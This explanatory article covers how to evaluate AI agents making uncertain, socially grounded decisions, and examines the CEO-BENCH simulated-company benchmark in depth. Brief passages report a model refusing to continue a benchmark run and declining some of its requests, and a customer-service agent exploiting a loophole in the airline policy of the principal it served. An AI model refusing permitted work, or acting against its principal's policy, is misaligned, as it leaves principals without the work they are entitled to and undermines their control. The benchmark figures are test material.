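# Testing AI agents that make decisions among people and under uncertainty

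## What makes these decisions hard to test

An AI agent is an AI model, together with its tools and memory, that takes a series of actions toward a goal. Many agents write software or look things up. Others set prices, place bets, negotiate, answer customers or run a small business, and their results depend partly on chance and partly on how people respond.

Suppose an agent sets a shop's prices and has to choose next week's price for a bag of coffee, which now costs £8. It has the sales records, the supplier's invoice and a note that the café across the road has closed. It chooses £8.60, and over the following week the shop sells fewer bags but earns slightly more. This result doesn't show whether £8.60 was a good price. Sales may have dropped because of the price, because of rain, or because a rival ran a promotion that the agent couldn't see. Some regulars may have paid the higher price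 once and decided not to come back. Nobody can run the same week again at £8 to compare.

It is easier to test whether an agent has fixed a software bug. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual method. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent a reported fault in a real Python project, then runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. The repair passes only if the failing tests now succeed and the tests that worked before still work. Such tests can have faults too. An audit of Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, found a test that expects a script at a file path the instructions never gave, so a competent agent could fail it. Somebody can find and fix a fault like that, but no change to a test can show how the week would have gone at £8.

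The shop also illustrates most of the terms used in testing. Its owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for. A supplier quoting a wholesale price is a *counterparty*, the person or agent on the other side of a deal or conversation. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on and receives information from during a test, such as the customers, the stock and the sales database. An *episode* is one complete run, from start to final score. If the shop is a simulation, a *seed* is the number that fixes its random events, so that testers can repeat the same weather and customer arrivals. A *baseline* is what testers compare the agent against, either the present human decision-maker or a simple policy, such as a fixed markup of 40% over cost.

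These distinctions change how one reads a result. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, put agents in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days, prices included, and ran each of 16 models three times with the same seed. GPT-5.6 Sol finished once with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in both other runs. The seed fixes the simulator's random draws but not the model's output, which varies from run to run, and a small difference early on can alter everything after it. A fixed rule that makes no use of a language model ended with $15.8 million, more than any agent's best run, although Chen and colleagues chose that rule by a grid search over its settings, an advantage no agent had. Two of the models also did worse when the researchers moved them into other harnesses, so a score belongs to a model in a harness and not to the model alone. (Usage varies, too. Grady,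 Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a football-betting test, call each of five runs over one fixture list a "seed".)

### What "high-entropy" means

"High-entropy" has no standard definition in agent testing. Research on exploration uses entropy to describe behavior. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) uses it to measure the diversity of the game states a player visits, and *Evaluating Environments Using Exploratory Agents* (2024) uses it to measure the unpredictability of an agent's path through a level. For decisions about prices and bets, it is more useful to measure uncertainty about the outcome. As a working definition, a decision is high-entropy when much of that uncertainty remains after the agent has used all the information available to it.

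The measure goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Write Y for the outcome and X for the information. For one particular state of information x, the uncertainty that remains, in bits, is

H(Y|X = x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average of this quantity over all the states of information that can arise, each weighted by its probability. It is zero if the information always settles the outcome. With n possible outcomes it can reach at most log₂ n, which happens when all of them stay equally likely.

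A football match is a simple example because it has only three possible results. Suppose the best forecast from everything known beforehand gives the home side a 0.45 chance of winning, a draw 0.27 and the away side 0.28. The entropy of the result is then 0.518 + 0.510 + 0.514, or about 1.54 bits. If the three results were equally likely, it would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the forecast removes only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty. A lopsided match, with chances of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, has an entropy of about 0.75 bits. If half of all matches were of each kind, H(Y|X) would be about 1.15 bits.

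*Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football* (2017) makes the same comparison with real forecasts, between the entropy of six models' predictions and that of a forecast giving each result a one-third chance. The six models were about equally informative on average. But a forecaster who is confident and wrong also produces low entropy. The working definition uses the true chances, which someone has to estimate in a real decision.

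Grady and colleagues restate a result that John Kelly published in 1956. At fair odds, a bettor who stakes money in proportion to the true chances has a long-run growth rate exactly equal to the information that the odds leave out. Suppose a bookmaker prices all three results of the first match as equally likely and takes no margin. A bettor who knows the true chances and spreads the whole bankroll across the results in those proportions multiplies it by 1.35 after a home win, by 0.81 after a draw and by 0.84 after an away win. The odds leave out only four hundredths of a bit, but that is enough for the money to grow by about 3% a match over many such matches, even though it shrinks after 55 in every 100. Because the best policy loses more often than it wins, a tester who watched one match, or five, could easily rate it below a bad one.

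Entropy still describes a decision only roughly. It ignores the stakes, so a coin toss for a penny and a coin toss for the shop both have one bit of entropy. And when the outcome is a sum of money instead of one of three results, the entropy depends on how finely the tester divides the range of possible sums.

### Four sources of difficulty

Chance, partial observability, non-stationarity and delayed feedback would each make the coffee price hard to judge, and writers often fail to distinguish them. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments in which researchers train and test agents, classes random noise as imperfect information, along with parts of a map the player cannot see. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) criticizes many benchmarks for withholding information but leaving out noise in how the environment behaves.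 The four are worth distinguishing because a tester has to handle each one differently.

Chance is the uncertainty that remains even when the agent has every relevant fact. *Soccer* (2010), a statistical analysis of match results, compares a match to two teams throwing a die. Each six is a goal, and each team's strength that season fixes its number of throws in advance. The paper also finds that journalists read too much into the final score and ignore how much of it was luck. In the shop example, chance affects how many people walk past on a wet Tuesday. The agent can't reduce this uncertainty with more research, so the tester can only run more episodes.

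Partial observability means that the agent sees only some of the facts that determine the result. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board, the shop agent sees what people bought but never what they would have been willing to pay. In CEO-BENCH, every simulated customer has a hidden maximum price and a hidden minimum quality, and the agent has to infer both from subscriptions, cancellations and complaints.

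Uncertainty about a result can come from luck or from missing information. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) use a standard formula to separate the two in *STORI*, a benchmark built from altered Atari games. Given what the agent can see, the variance of the result equals the average variance within each possible hidden state, which is due to luck, plus the variance between the states' average results, which is due to missing information. As an invented example, suppose that at £8.60 the shop would sell an average of 100 bags a week if its customers care little about price and 60 if they care a lot, and that its records fit both possibilities equally well. Suppose also that random arrivals give a variance equal to the average in each case. Luck then contributes 80 (the mean of 100 and 60), and missing information contributes 400 (each average is 20 from the midpoint, and 20 squared is 400). Finding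 out which kind of customers the shop has would remove five sixths of the total variance, and the agent might be able to do that with a small price trial. An agent that pays for the trial may therefore be deciding better than one that guesses and gets lucky, even if the lucky one makes more profit that month.

In a non-stationary setting, the underlying rules or probabilities change over time. Grady and colleagues point out that a bishop moves the same way in every game of chess. Home advantage in European football, however, weakened when pandemic restrictions limited crowds at the end of the 2019–20 season, which biased older forecasting models. In the shop's case, the café's closure may have changed who comes in for coffee. Non-stationarity can be hard to distinguish from partial observability. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that the world looks non-stationary to any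 agent of limited capacity. For example, to an agent with no record of school holidays, a regular yearly pattern looks like a change in the customers. True change creates an extra problem for the tester, because an agent's score from last year may not reflect how well it would do in the current market.

When feedback is delayed, the effects of a decision usually arrive after the agent has made several others. In CEO-BENCH, the costs of an action often come immediately, while its effects on revenue, customer loyalty and reputation take weeks. Raising the price of a bag of coffee might bring in more money in the first week but drive regulars away in the sixth, after the agent has changed the price five more times. A test that stops after a month would reward the increase. If a price takes a quarter to show its full effect, even a year-long test gives only four separate readings, however many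 prices the agent set.

There is some evidence that the ability to cope with one of these difficulties does not carry over to the others. Barsainyan and colleagues trained two game-playing algorithms under several kinds of uncertainty. In Breakout, random events outside the player's control, such as a ball bouncing off a block without destroying it, cut performance to 15% of normal. In Boxing, hiding the clock and the score slightly improved one algorithm's performance. But these algorithms were not language models, and each condition had only three training runs.

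*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests five language models in a grid game with hidden rules, noise and mid-game changes. The models' ranking changed with the size of the grid. Gemini 3 Pro led on the smallest grid with 50% success, but on the middle-sized one it fell to 28%, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 42%. Each figure is based on only 50 games and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance alone could explain much of the change in ranking.

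### When the result depends on people

Here, a decision is "socially grounded" if its result depends on people who have their own aims, respond to the agent and judge it by social norms. This term has no settled meaning in the field either.

Suppose an agent handles buying and pricing for a shop that sells coffee. The supplier wants a higher wholesale price and may exaggerate what other shops pay. If the agent gives a discount to anyone who threatens to leave, regulars learn to threaten, so past sales don't show how customers would respond to a policy the shop has never tried. Norms are harder to put into a score. If a water main bursts and the agent doubles the price of bottled water, the water sells out and the week's profit is excellent, but the neighbourhood holds it against the shop. The owner may never have written down a rule against it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka give a similar example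 from a hospital, where an agent told to bring supplies to a room has to work out for itself who may enter, when the ward should be quiet and how much disturbance a faster delivery is worth.

Most coding tests have no other decision-makers who pursue their own aims and respond to the agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes SWE-bench as a single-agent environment, meaning it has one decision-maker. The survey also describes AvalonBench, a game in which language models with hidden roles cooperate, deceive and sabotage. These players do have aims and respond to each other, but deceit is part of the game, whereas a shopkeeper who deceived customers would soon lose them.

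Even a simple customer-service test can be hard to score when the customer and the company want different things. Anthropic reports that in a simulated flight booking, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected, which the test marked as a failure. Anthropic considers this the better solution for the user, which seems fair, but the agent was acting for the airline, which might disagree.

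High entropy and social grounding can occur separately. Roulette has high entropy but no social grounding. Refusing a refund to an old customer may have a quite predictable result that depends entirely on manners and fairness. Setting the coffee price involves both high entropy and social grounding.

### What a good test needs

Realism is how closely a test matches the conditions in which people would use the agent. It often conflicts with reproducibility, which is whether someone else can repeat the test and get the same result within stated error. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. A simulated shop whose customers never leave has low construct validity as a test of running a shop, because it measures how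 fast an agent finds the highest price it can charge.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers all kinds of benchmarks through 2024, and many of them are more like exams than like running a shop. Error bars matter less for an exam with fixed answers than for a test of pricing decisions.

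Tests of agents that decide under uncertainty and among people differ most in how much of the real world they contain. From least to most, and only roughly (a replay of real events contains nobody who can respond, while a simulated customer responds without being real), they are:

- simulated businesses, in which software generates the customers, the rivals and the shocks;
- negotiation and competition between AI agents, whose counterparties respond but are not people;
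- conversations with a user simulator, a language model that plays the part of a human user;
- backtests, which replay recorded events, such as a football season, and reveal them to the agent in order;
- forecasts of events that have not happened yet;
- sessions with real people in the part of customer or counterparty;
- small businesses that agents run with real money;
- controlled trials and monitored use, in which the agent does the actual job and testers compare it with a baseline.

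## Scoring decisions when luck affects the result

All of these tests have to score an agent's decisions. Scoring them by the result, such as profit or the price agreed, can be misleading because a good decision can end badly. Suppose the coffee shop's agent buys croissants at £1 each, sells them at £3 and throws away the leftovers. Tomorrow either 20 or 40 customers will want one, with equal probability. If the agent orders 40, it makes £80 on a busy day and £20 on a quiet one, an average of £50. If it orders 20, it makes £40 either way. Ordering 40 is better for an owner who cares about average profit, but half the time it earns £20 less than ordering 20 would have.

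### Outcome bias

People tend to rate a decision lower after a bad result, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. The students rated the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points.

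A student might suspect that the physician knew something the description left out, so in another experiment 40 students rated choices between gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, and the instructions ruled out hidden information. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 scored 7.5 if the gamble paid and −6.5 if it didn't.

Outcome bias can lead people to rate the better decision-maker below the worse one. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, which is half red. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, than after a red one. But when the classmate drew black,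 switched and lost again, 12 students became less willing to let him choose for them and 3 became more willing. When he drew red, switched and won again, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. In the original study, researchers asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Only 44 people in the replication agreed with those seven, and they still rated successes higher (1.71 against 0.96).

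Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, if the judge has no other way to find out. This seldom applies to testers, who usually have a log of everything the agent saw. Results over a series of similar decisions also help to show what the odds are, which is why testers run many episodes.

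AI agents can misjudge their own past decisions in a similar way. Some agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. A log of past runs showed that the better tool had worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. Eleven models each wrote a lesson about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the log, and chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note.

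Some of those choices were not clearly mistakes, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 when it didn't. The effect also varied by model, and for five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the study ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. Telling the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the overall rate to 7.5%. If an agent keeps such notes between episodes, bad luck in one can affect the next, so a tester can't treat the episodes as independent.

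### How many decisions a test needs

Averaging over many decisions reduces the effect of luck, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose an agent makes even-money bets of £1 and wins 51% of them. Its edge, the average profit per bet, is £0.51 − £0.49 = £0.02. The standard deviation of a single bet is almost exactly £1, so the average profit over n bets has a standard error of about £1/√n.

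Under the usual 5% test, the tester accepts that the agent has an edge if its average profit is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real edge to pass this test 80% of the time (a power of 80%), it has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors in size. The number of bets is then

n = (2.8/0.02)² = 19,600

A Premier League season has 380 matches. With one £1 bet on each, the standard error of the average profit is about 5p per bet, so it would take about 52 seasons to detect this edge reliably. In any one season, the agent would have about a 35% chance of losing money and about a 6% chance of passing the test. One season would be enough to reliably detect an edge of about 14p per £1, which means winning 57% of even-money bets.

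Losses are also hard to interpret. Grady and colleagues put the bookmakers' margin in KellyBench, the football-betting test, at about 5.3%. A bettor with no skill would therefore lose about 5p per £1 bet, which is only about one standard error below breaking even.

### Giving two agents the same luck

The number of decisions depends on the square of the noise, so halving the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter. When a test compares two agents, the tester can remove much of the noise by giving both the same random events. If each agent's score has variance σ² and the scores have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

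σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If two agents face separate random events, the correlation ρ between their results is zero, and the variance of the difference is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of each agent's results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces this variance to a tenth. Suppose two pricing agents each have weekly profits with a standard deviation of £200, and the tester compares them over 20 independent simulated weeks. The standard error of the average difference is £63 if each agent gets its own weather and customers, but £20 if they share them and the correlation is 0.9.

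Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing government policies with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality (the Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfect equality) was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same runs as if they were unrelated, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which is too wide to show whether inequality fell. Correlations should be lower with language-model agents, because the seed fixed all the randomness in this simulator, including the learning, but does not fix a language model's output.

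Sharing a seed can also fail because many simulations take all their random numbers from one sequence. If one agent offers free samples, the simulator may use an extra number to decide whether a passer-by stops. Every later number then serves a different purpose, and the two agents no longer get the same weather. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for simulations of disease. Its method gives each type of random decision its own sequence, moves that sequence to a known position at every time step and assigns each simulated person a fixed place in it. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten.

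Even when two agents face the same random events, their worlds diverge once they act differently. If one agent's prices have driven away the regulars by March, a sunny Saturday in June brings it little extra trade, while the other agent's shop is full. Their scores become less correlated, however the random numbers are arranged. Shared events can even make the comparison noisier. If one agent stocks ice cream and the other hot chocolate, a heatwave helps the first and hurts the second, which makes the correlation negative. At a correlation (ρ) of −0.5, the variance of the difference between their scores is 50% higher than with separate events. The tester can estimate ρ from the paired scores to see whether sharing events helped.

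### One world or many

A "world" here means one set of random events, such as a year's weather, customers and rival promotions. An agent's score varies between worlds because some years are better for business than others. It also varies between runs in the same world.

Suppose yearly profit has a standard deviation of £300 between worlds and £200 between runs in the same world, and the tester can run 20 episodes. If all 20 are in one world, the standard error of the average appears to be 200/√20, or £45. But as an estimate of profit in a typical year, the average has a standard error of √(300² + 200²/20), or £303, because every run uses the same year, which may have been unusual. Running one episode in each of 20 worlds reduces the standard error to √((300² + 200²)/20), or £81.

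*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calls the share of the variance that comes from differences between worlds the "luck share", λ. In the shop example, λ is 90,000/130,000, or 0.69. G runs in one world estimate the average only as precisely as G/(1 + (G − 1)λ) independent runs would, so the 20 runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. To measure λ, Sakib runs an agent eight times in each of eight worlds and compares the variation between the worlds' averages with the variation inside each world. Part of the variation between averages has to be subtracted, because averages of eight runs would differ somewhat even if all the worlds were identical.

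Repeated runs in one world can show how consistent an agent is and whether it usually beats another agent in that world. Showing that it would also do better next year requires testing in many worlds. CEO-BENCH uses a single seed and KellyBench uses five runs over one season, so each supports only claims about the one world it used. The most informative way to compare agents is to run them all in the same large set of worlds. If a simulator generates those worlds, the results apply only to the kinds of years it can produce.

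### Forecasts, regret and risk

Some agents state probabilities before they act, and a tester can score these directly. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

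Suppose the shop's supplier delivers on time on 70% of days. An agent that forecasts 70% scores 0.09 when the delivery is on time and 0.49 when it is late. It averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An agent that forecasts 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, an average of 0.25. The overconfident agent gets the better score on 70% of days but does worse in the long run. If the score were the distance between p and o, an agent would score better by exaggerating, because a forecast of 100% would average 0.30 and a forecast of 70% would average 0.42.

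If an agent forecasts probability p and the true probability is q, its average Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second from the forecaster's error. Here the first term is 0.21, and the second is 0.04 for the overconfident agent. But a good forecast doesn't guarantee a good decision. An agent could forecast deliveries perfectly and still order far too much milk. In betting, as Grady and colleagues explain, even an accurate forecaster makes money only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, and it can still go broke by betting too much.

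*Regret* scores a decision by how much it loses on average compared with the best policy available to someone with the same information. In the croissant example, ordering 20 has a regret of £10 and ordering 40 has none, whether the day turns out busy or quiet. Comparing each choice with the best one in hindsight would instead count a £20 loss against the agent for ordering 40 on a quiet day, although nobody could have known the day would be quiet. To calculate regret, the tester needs the true odds and the best policy. A simulator's designers know the odds, but in a long simulation they seldom know the best policy, so they use the best one anyone has found.

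Average profit and regret both give equal weight to a pound lost and a pound gained, which may not suit the principal. Suppose four agents each start with £100 and make 100 even-money bets, each with a 55% chance of winning. The agents differ only in the fraction of their current money they stake on each bet.

| Share staked | Mean final sum | Median final sum | Chance of losing at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
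| Nothing | £100 | £100 | 0 |
| 10% | £270 | £165 | about 0.3% |
| 30% | £1,922 | £20 | about 38% |
| Everything | £1.38 million | £0 | almost certain |

The agent that stakes everything has by far the highest mean result, because it would win an enormous sum if it won all 100 bets. A tester could run it a million times and see it go bankrupt every time. The 10% agent has the best median result, and the agent that never bets has the best worst case. KellyBench scores the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, which would favor the 10% agent. But the logarithm of a zero bankroll is minus infinity, so one bankruptcy makes the average score meaningless, and the tester has to report bankruptcies separately.

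An investor who runs hundreds of small, independent shops might reasonably want the highest average result, within limits, while an owner with one shop would care more about avoiding ruin. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that benchmarks should report the extremes and the severity of failures as well as averages. Measuring these takes many more runs, since an outcome that occurs in 0.3% of runs will probably not appear in the first hundred.

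### Three baselines

A profit of £5,000 means little until the tester knows which other strategies could have earned it. Every test of this kind needs three baselines, and each should face the same random events as the agent.

The simplest baseline is to do nothing, which for the shop means leaving every price alone. KellyBench requires at least one bet on each of about 120 matchdays but allows bets of a penny. An agent that bet a penny each matchday and lost every time would lose only about £1.20 of its initial £220. Every model that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average, and the best lost 8%, so they all did worse than that agent would have.

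Comparing the agent with a simple rule, such as a fixed markup of 40%, shows whether the job needs a language model. The tester has to choose the rule beforehand or tune it on other simulated worlds. The tuned rule in CEO-BENCH is a better guide to what was possible in that simulation than to what a sensible owner would have achieved.

The third baseline is a competent person with the same information, tools and time. If an experienced shopkeeper also loses money, the task may be close to impossible, and the agent's loss is little evidence about its ability. If the shopkeeper does well, the result shows how much the agent could improve. This baseline costs the most, and because one person's result is as subject to luck as one agent's, the tester needs several people or several episodes per person.

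### Judging the result, the reasoning or the consistency

An outcome score measures what the principal usually wants, such as profit, and is hard to dispute, but it also reflects luck. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, adds that outcomes measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the agent had enough information to learn the real odds.

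A process score judges how the agent decided, given what it could know. Grady and colleagues added an expert rubric to KellyBench because a season's returns are so noisy, and some negotiation tests score whether an agent checked the facts before it signed. Pan and colleagues would fail a system that reaches a correct answer by invalid reasoning, and pass one that recognizes it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person. Process scores can give useful information after a single episode, but they depend on someone's idea of good practice, so an agent with an unusual but effective method may lose marks. The reasoning a model writes down may also differ from what produced its decision. Graders who know the result are likely to show outcome bias, so the tester should hide the result from them.

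Using language models as graders brings other biases. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports that a model judge gave its highest rating to the system with the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions, and it did so at length and with confidence, a style that model judges tend to rate highly. The study took its outcomes from its own reference model, not from real cases, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

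A tester can also check whether an agent's choices obey principles of rational choice. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) lists 64 such principles and skills, from arithmetic to game theory, and provides multiple-choice tests for 49 of them. In one question, the model chooses which of two jobs has the higher expected salary. One pays $82,500, and the other pays $75,000 with a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus, so the second is higher, at $85,000. In another, the model decides whether to finish a software project after a rival's product has cut the project's expected revenue. The money already spent should not affect the answer. *STEER* tests the same principle in several settings, such as finance and medicine, and one of its scores is the model's worst result across them.

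Because these questions have right answers, luck hardly matters. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 14 models in the original study, did well on the easier levels but no better than guessing on questions about the best response to an opponent's move. Those models are now old. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight well-known human biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. Such tests show whether a model can apply a principle when a question sets it out clearly, but not whether an agent in the middle of a 500-day simulation will notice for itself that it is spending more on a failing plan because of what it has already spent.

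Helzner's method needs no answer key. It fits a statistical model to an agent's choices and estimates how closely they follow expected utility, on a scale from choosing at random to always taking the best option by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Helzner tried it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns. The choices revealed much less about what the models believed or wanted than about how consistently they chose. This is a serious gap because consistent choices can rest on false beliefs. For example, a coffee shop agent that is certain customers never leave could consistently raise prices every week and lose all its customers.

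## Simulated businesses

In a simulated business, software generates the customers, rivals and shocks, so the tester can look up facts that nobody running a real shop could know. If the coffee shop were simulated, the tester could see how many regulars would leave at £8.60 and rerun the same week at £8. CEO-BENCH, which simulates a software company, shows how such a test works and how hard its results can be to interpret.

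### How CEO-BENCH works

The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells subscription software. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has after 500 days. If the cash drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the episode ends. Chen and colleagues give the agent 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity, pay for customer support and negotiate with large clients. The agent uses them by writing Python programs. It can also search a database of 19 tables, including orders, subscriptions, support tickets and the cash ledger. It can take any number of steps in a simulated week before it moves the clock forward.

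The market has 26 groups of customers, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover some of them. Customers in the same group are similar but differ in how much they use the product and in their hidden limits on price and quality. The agent also can't see how satisfied customers are or when a rival will release something new.

The market changes during the run. A rival launches products at random times, and each launch raises the quality that customers expect. These launches tend to get bigger over time. The rival also copies part of any general improvement the agent makes to its product, but improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. Customers' tastes drift, and the economy goes through booms and slumps that affect what customers will pay. The agent learns about the economy only from delayed averages.

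### One price change, step by step

Suppose NovaMind has 3,000 customers on a $25 plan and the agent raises the price to $30. The increase doesn't affect the company's cash immediately, because customers pay every 30 days. If their billing dates are spread evenly, about 700 of them face the new price in the first week.

On each customer's billing date, the simulator checks two conditions. Customer i accepts a plan at price C only if

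C ≤ cᵢ and Qᵢ ≥ Rᵢ(C)

where cᵢ is the most the customer will pay, Qᵢ is the quality the customer experiences and Rᵢ(C) is the quality the customer requires at that price. The required quality rises with the price. If several plans pass, the customer takes the one with the most quality to spare, and if none passes, the customer cancels. Say that 10% cancel over the first month (the numbers in this example are invented). The other 2,700 pay $81,000, which is $6,000 more than the company would have earned at $25.

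Other effects take longer. A customer's satisfaction is a moving average of Qᵢ − Rᵢ(C), so it falls over many days after a price rise. Less satisfied customers report more problems, and unresolved problems lower the quality they experience. Each cancellation hurts the company's reputation within that customer's group, and some of the harm spreads to related groups. The simulator multiplies the expected number of new prospects by this reputation, so when it falls, each advertising dollar brings in fewer prospects on average.

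Suppose that 5% of customers leave each month for other reasons, and that before the price rise 150 new customers replaced them each month. From the second month after the rise, the damaged reputation reduces the number of new customers to 60 a month.

| Month | Paying customers | Revenue | Total gain or loss compared with $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | $81,000 | +$6,000 |
| 2 | 2,625 | $78,750 | +$9,750 |
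| 3 | 2,554 | $76,613 | +$11,363 |
| 4 | 2,486 | $74,582 | +$10,944 |
| 5 | 2,422 | $72,653 | +$8,597 |
| 6 | 2,361 | $70,820 | +$4,417 |
| 7 | 2,303 | $69,079 | −$1,504 |

The price rise looks like a success after three months, but in the seventh month it turns out to have cost the company money. By then the agent has probably changed many other things, and a rival may have launched a product that also makes customers leave. The agent sees only that cancellations are up. The tester can find the cause by running the same seed again without the price rise. CEO-BENCH makes this easier by giving different parts of the simulation separate random number generators.

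### Which models made money

The newest version of the CEO-BENCH paper covers 16 models, with three runs each. In 25 of the 48 runs the company went bankrupt. Only three models finished above the starting $1 million even in their best run, and all 16 ended below the rule-based program. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
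| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reports very different numbers for an earlier version, with results for 14 models from June 2026. Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million, so all three beat the program. However, one of Fable 5's three runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and Chen and colleagues noted on their project page that Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests Fable 5 refused in the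 other two.

The program scored $15.76 million in both versions, which suggests that the market did not become harder and that the researchers changed how they ran the agents. But the program never negotiates with large clients or does market research, so a change to those parts of the simulation would not affect its score. Luck could also explain some of the difference. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs in each version, so each of its scores depends on a single surviving run. In the newer version, it had $6.58 million at one point and lost nearly all of it.

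The designers tuned the program's settings by trying 24 combinations, and the program also had information that the agents weren't given. The winning version sells to one customer group throughout and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group. It advertises in the channel that works best for the group, which it looks up in the simulator's own table, whereas the agents have to work out the best channel from their sales records.

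CEO-BENCH also estimates that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion. The estimate assumes that the company wins and keeps all 26 customer groups at the highest prices they would accept, then cuts the total roughly in half to allow for delays and failed deals. Nobody has shown a strategy that comes close to that amount. The estimate doesn't show what a competent manager would earn, and CEO-BENCH compares its agents with a program rather than with people.

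The score has a construct validity problem because it counts only cash. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early in its best run and had no customers left by the middle. GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Both still finished above $1 million. A real owner would object to an agent that lost all the company's customers, since a software company with loyal customers is usually worth far more than its cash. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the last week, but their remaining value didn't count toward its score. A test could fix this by adding a value for the remaining subscriptions, or by not telling the agent when the run will end.

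### What three runs can show

One good run shows that a model can succeed in this market but gives little evidence of how often it would. Ranking models by their best run also favors erratic ones. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of a great result in each run, at least one of three runs will be great about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), but a principal who hires the agent for one company will get that result only a third of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second by best run but eleventh or lower by average days survived, behind several models that never made a profit.

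Three runs can sometimes show that a model is unreliable. If GPT-5.6 Sol had only a 5% chance of bankruptcy in this market, two or more bankruptcies in three runs would happen less than 1% of the time. Surviving all three runs doesn't establish that a model is reliable, though, because a model with a 50% chance of bankruptcy would still do so one time in eight.

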